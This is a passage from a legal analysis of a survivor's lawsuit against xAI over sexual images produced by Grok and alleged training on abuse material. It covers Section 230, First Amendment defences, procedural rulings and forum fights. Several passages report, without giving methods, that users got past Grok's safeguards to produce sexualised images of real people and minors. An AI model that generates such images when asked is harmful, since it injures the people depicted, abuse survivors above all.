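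MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The ruling therefore gives Doe no precedent on whether Grok's pictures are protected speech.

xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. The judges may have doubts about the law, particularly as this is the court that treated some morphed images as protected speech in *United States v. Anderson*. They may instead have thought that penalties of $500,000 were too great a risk to impose before a full hearing. Nobody outside the court can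 tell which.

Even a complete victory for xAI in Minnesota would do little to defeat Doe's claims. xAI's two main objections to the Minnesota law are that it covers lawful pictures of adults and that it doesn't require the company to know about a particular image. Neither objection applies to Section 2252A, which covers only child pornography and requires knowledge.

### Whether either defence reaches training

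Section 230 applies differently to the claim that xAI trained Grok on images of Doe's abuse. The third part of the test favours xAI, since other people clearly made those images. But xAI has trouble with the second part, because a company that copies a file into a private dataset for its own use isn't publishing it, and could delete the copy without removing anything from the internet.

xAI could point out that the Twitter case also included a possession claim, which Section 230 barred. But Twitter possessed the boys' video only because it hosted a user's post, so the claim amounted to a complaint that it hadn't removed the post. A training file has no such connection to a decision about what the public can see.

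xAI might add that it could comply only by checking billions of third-party files, and the Ninth Circuit often treats a duty to monitor content as a publisher's duty. *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019) suggests an answer. The city had barred rental websites from taking bookings for unregistered homes. The websites said this forced them to monitor their listings, but the court held that they only had to check booking requests, which were internal and not public. Screening a private dataset seems similar. The argument would be closer for the recycling claim if xAI trained directly on posts that X was still hosting, but Doe could again separate the training copy from the public post.

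The First Amendment gives xAI an even weaker defence to the claims about training, because it doesn't protect possession of child pornography, even for a lawful purpose. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a journalist who had sent and received such images and said he was researching a story. A developer that says it needed the data to build a tool for expression would have a weaker claim than a reporter.

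The First Amendment could still affect the remedy. An order to destroy abuse images in a dataset would not suppress protected speech, but an order to shut down Grok's image model would also prevent users from making millions of lawful images. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), an injunction that restricts speech may burden no more of it than necessary. xAI could use that rule to argue for filters or retraining instead of a shutdown.

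## xAI's response and the court rulings

As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of Doe's case, and xAI doesn't seem to have publicly responded to her specific allegations. The main procedural rulings in the class actions over Grok's images come from the January case and concern the plaintiffs' names and the choice of court.

### The August case so far

When Hetzscholdt described the docket on 30 August, it contained only initial procedural filings. No published report since then describes an answer from xAI, a motion to dismiss or transfer, a new judge, or the outcome of the conference set for 25 November.

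xAI has not necessarily missed a deadline. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond once the plaintiff serves the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to waive formal service. Doe had 90 days to serve xAI, until 24 November. If she asked for a waiver near the end of that period, xAI's response would be due in late January 2027, and the parties could agree on a later date.

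The conference's main purpose is to set a timetable for discovery and motions, so it would not have decided liability. It may not have happened on the planned date, because Magistrate Judge Cousins needs both sides' consent to keep the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Doe v. Mullin*, an unrelated case before him, shows that the plaintiff declined consent on 19 May 2026. The clerk then announced that the court would randomly assign a district judge, and cancelled every hearing in that case on Cousins's calendar. If Doe or xAI declined, the November conference would probably have been cancelled too.

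Doe's case could also reach a new judge if the court treated it as related to another Grok case. The local rules allow this when cases involve much the same parties or events and separate judges would risk duplicating work or reaching conflicting results. The judge with the earliest case decides, so a request to relate Doe's case to the January one would go to Judge Pitts. He already knows xAI's procedural arguments, but xAI could object that Doe's training claim depends on different evidence.

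### What xAI and Musk have said

SpaceX did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Doe's suit, according to Citizen Digital's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*, and xAI did not answer CyberScoop. xAI had also not responded when NPR asked in July about the March case, according to the NPR story that Michigan Public carried.

Musk made his best-known denial on X on 14 January, seven months before Doe sued. He wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, adding "Literally zero". CyberScoop reports that he also implied users were mainly responsible for Grok's pictures and said the model "will refuse to produce anything illegal".

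Musk's denial covers only what he himself knew, and only pictures of naked minors. Some pictures of clothed children also meet the federal definition of child pornography, so the denial could be accurate even if Grok had made illegal images. It also does not cover what was in Grok's training data.

It also doesn't settle what xAI knew, because other people at the company may have known more than Musk did. Silverman cites Oregon's allegation that xAI has sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since the start of 2025. Those reports show that the company was handling a large amount of suspected material, but they could concern files that users uploaded, so they don't prove that anyone at xAI had seen an illegal picture made by Grok.

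xAI gave a much fuller statement on 23 November, after Oregon and Virginia sued on the same day. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that when "bad actors found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier this year", it promptly tightened the tool's protections. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's assurance that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal. But xAI did not say what those users had managed to produce, or when it found out.

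Doe could use xAI's statement in court, because the rule against hearsay doesn't exclude a party's own words when its opponent offers them. The statement would help her show that people got past Grok's safeguards, but it wouldn't support her training claim, because xAI said nothing about where its training images came from.

Public assurances create a separate legal risk for xAI. Oregon is suing under its consumer protection law and alleges that the company misled people about Grok's safety, including through X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. An overstatement about safeguards could therefore be evidence of the violation in Oregon's case, whereas Doe doesn't need to show that xAI misled anyone.

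### The limits xAI placed on Grok

xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January. On 14 January, the day of Musk's denial, X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said that X was removing CSAM and non-consensual nudity.

The announced measures applied to Grok's account on X, but people can also use Grok through a separate app and website. Oregon alleges that in later tests, Grok still produced sexualised images in some circumstances. By November, xAI was describing broader protections "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people", but that description does not indicate how often they fail.

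Doe's lawyers can make only limited use of these changes. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from proving negligence, culpable conduct or a defective design with evidence of a safety measure that the defendant adopted after the injury. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to fix dangerous products. But if xAI argued that stronger safeguards were impractical, Doe could use the January changes to show that they were feasible.

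The date of each picture of Doe will matter too. If Grok made it before 14 January, xAI can say that it has since fixed the problem. For any later picture, Doe can argue that xAI already knew its safeguards had failed and kept the service running.

### xAI's attempt to name the January plaintiffs

In May, xAI asked the court to make the January plaintiffs use their real names, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*. The company filed a separate motion aimed at one of them, South Carolina Roe, whose father allegedly used Grok on images of her as a minor.

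Federal rules normally require a complaint to name the parties, but the Ninth Circuit lets a plaintiff use a pseudonym if her need for anonymity outweighs the harm to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who she is. xAI argued that the plaintiffs had no compelling privacy interest and that pseudonyms would complicate its witness interviews and raise its costs.

Judge Pitts ruled against xAI on 30 July, allowing the plaintiffs to remain anonymous. According to internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, he found their fear of retaliation reasonable because people who publicly criticised Grok's deepfakes had often faced harassment. He considered the plaintiffs especially vulnerable because anyone who learned their names could use Grok to make more pictures of them. Publishing the names could also help strangers find existing pictures.

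The ruling puts xAI at little disadvantage, since the pseudonyms apply only to public filings. The company can still learn the plaintiffs' identities during discovery, and the judge left open whether they must use their full names at trial.

Doe has an even stronger case for anonymity. Publishing her name could lead people to images of her actual abuse as well as AI-generated ones, and the law treats her as the victim of a crime regardless of what Grok did. But xAI singled out Roe, who also says Grok was used on images of her as a child, so Doe should probably expect a similar motion.

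### The attempt to pause the January case

xAI also asked Pitts to pause the January case during related criminal proceedings. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that Roe learned in February of her father's arrest on charges related to possessing and distributing CSAM. Federal law requires a judge to pause a child's injury suit while a criminal case over the same occurrence is pending, under § 3509(k) of Title 18, and xAI may have been relying on that rule.

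Pitts refused on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

xAI could try the same argument against Doe, whose complaint says that CSAM of her has turned up in criminal investigations and arrests. It would face two obstacles. The statute defines a child as someone under 18, and Doe is an adult. A prosecution of one user over his own pictures may also not involve the "same occurrence" as xAI's decisions about how to train Grok.

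### The Texas clause

In the same ruling, Pitts refused to move the January case to Texas. xAI had relied on X's terms of service, which have required users to sue in Texas since 15 November 2024. The previous terms required them to sue in California, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024).

X had moved its headquarters to Bastrop, near Austin, two months earlier, but Bastrop isn't in the federal district that X chose. Eric Goldman told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping". The district's small Fort Worth bench includes Judge Reed O'Connor, who has handled two Musk-related suits and listed Tesla stock in his 2023 financial disclosure. X did not explain its choice when KQED asked.

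Under *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), federal judges enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but exceptional cases. The parties therefore mostly argue about whether the plaintiff agreed to it.

xAI said that the three January plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms, and had kept using their accounts until June. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified who saw which. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future revisions. The lawyers also objected that X had changed its terms while the lawsuit was under way.

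Two weeks before Doe sued, another San Jose judge, Beth Labson Freeman, rejected a similar argument about Grok's own terms. Austin Skaggs, a Grok user, had accused xAI of disclosing his private queries to other companies. Freeman found the notice about the terms too easy to miss, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. On the sign-up page, the notice was in grey text at the bottom of a black screen, well away from most of the buttons. On the chat page, a large empty space separated it from the box where users type.

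Freeman explained why five earlier rulings had gone the other way:

| Case | Date | Why the Texas clause applied |
|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. X Corp.* | 1 October 2025 | The judge did not consider whether the parties had formed a contract |
| *Eliza Labs v. X Corp.* | 27 October 2025 | The plaintiff conceded seeing the terms |
| *Doe v. X Corp.* | 6 November 2025 | Blue links between the buttons, a banner shown over a month and press coverage of the change |
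| *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp.* | 20 November 2025 | Blue links between the buttons |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | 23 June 2026 | The plaintiff conceded seeing the terms |

The *Doe v. X Corp.* decision in this table is different from the Ninth Circuit's August 2025 decision about the two boys. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), another judge in the Northern District of California followed the decision in the table, but Trupia had not opposed the transfer, so that ruling adds little support.

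Ashley St. Clair's case shows how hard xAI will fight over where a case is heard. After she sued in New York over sexualised images of her, xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that her New York suit breached its terms. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. Judge O'Connor is hearing the Texas suit. In New York, St. Clair asked a federal appeals court to stop the transfer of her case, but the trial judge refused to pause the transfer in the meantime, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

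### Whether the clause could apply to Doe

A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. It is unclear from published accounts of Doe's complaint whether she has ever had an X or Grok account. She learned of the new images from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which doesn't show whether she had ever used either service.

If Doe never used them, xAI would have no "Got it" click or sign-up screen to rely on. Roe is the closest comparison, because nobody alleges that she uses X. Pitts kept her claims in San Jose along with the other three plaintiffs'. That outcome alone doesn't show whether he thought the X users had never agreed to the Texas clause or that splitting the case would be unfair or inefficient. His reason would matter if Doe turned out to have an account.

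The Ninth Circuit sometimes applies such a clause to people who didn't sign the contract, if their dispute is closely related to the contract. In *Manetti-Farrow v. Gucci* (1988), it let companies in the Gucci group rely on a clause in a distribution contract that only one of them had signed. But those companies took part in the business relationship that the contract governed. A child abuse survivor has no comparable connection to an agreement between X and a stranger who asks Grok for a picture of her.

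xAI might point out that Doe herself relies on its terms to argue that Grok's outputs go back into training. She uses them only as evidence of what xAI does, though, and isn't claiming any right under them. Courts are more likely to hold an outsider to a contract when she is trying to benefit from it.

Even if Doe has an account, xAI would need to show that she saw the terms and that they cover harm unconnected to her own use of the service. If xAI relies on X's terms, it would also need to show that it can enforce X Corp.'s contract.

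### The March case

The March case could be the most useful guide for Doe, because the plaintiffs are suing the same company under Masha's Law. No ruling on their claims appears to have been published since they amended their complaint in July. An amended complaint replaces the original, so xAI would have to direct any motion to dismiss at the new version.

The amendment adds more detailed evidence about xAI's conduct. Lieff Cabraser says that when xAI reported the images of Jane Doe 4, it left out the internet address her stepfather had used to make them. xAI allegedly did not answer investigators' repeated requests for the address, which delayed them for weeks. Michigan Public reports that, according to her lawyer, police said the stepfather had used Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. This could help show that Grok's safeguards were weaker than its rivals',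 but the account is third-hand, and the plaintiffs would need direct evidence at trial.

The new claims against Stability AI may also matter to Doe. The plaintiffs allege that Stability trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain CSAM, and a ruling on that allegation could be the first to consider an AI developer's liability for training on CSAM. Stability could reply that it released those versions in 2022, before David Thiel's study of LAION-5B made the problem widely known. xAI would find it harder to argue that the problem was not yet widely known, because it announced its Aurora image model a year after the study.

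### Which rulings bind the court in Doe's case

A federal trial judge in San Jose must follow the Supreme Court and the published decisions of the Ninth Circuit. Decisions by other appeals courts and other trial judges, even in the same courthouse, are only persuasive. If Doe's case stays with a different judge, that judge could disagree with Pitts on every point.

| Ruling | Weight in Doe's case | What it decided |
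|---|---|---|
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Binding | The First Amendment protects virtual child pornography that involves no real child and is not obscene |
| *Elden v. Nirvana* (2023) | Binding | Republishing child pornography can cause a new injury |
| *Doe v. X Corp.* (August 2025) | Binding | Section 230 bars some claims over users' posts but not others |
| *Doe v. Boland* (2012) | Persuasive | Victims can recover damages for morphed images under Masha's Law |
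| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Persuasive | Section 230 did not defeat claims over AI-written advertisements at an early stage |
| The July and September rulings in the January case | Persuasive | The plaintiffs can stay anonymous, and their case continues in San Jose |
| *Skaggs v. X.AI* (August 2026) | Persuasive | Grok's terms did not bind one user |

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Doe v. X Corp.* in September 2025, according to the Supreme Court docket, so the judge in *Jane Doe 1 v. xAI* has to apply that decision as it stands. Its effect depends on whether the judge sees Grok's images as xAI's content or as its users' content.

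The rulings on pseudonyms, pauses and transfers don't address whether xAI broke the law, and neither do the preliminary orders in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law. An Amsterdam court dealt more directly with the underlying conduct in March 2026, when it banned Grok from generating non-consensual nude images and set daily fines, according to PPC Land. That ruling doesn't bind American judges or settle what Doe must prove under US criminal statutes.

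If xAI moved Doe's case to Texas, the judge there would normally follow Fifth Circuit precedent instead of the Ninth Circuit's. *United States v. Mecham*, which denied First Amendment protection to morphed images, would be binding in Doe's favour, while *Elden* would be only persuasive. She would also have to deal with *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), in which the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a social network from a suit by a girl who was sexually assaulted by a man she had met through it. Doe could distinguish that case because MySpace had only carried messages between its users, whereas Grok allegedly made the pictures of her.
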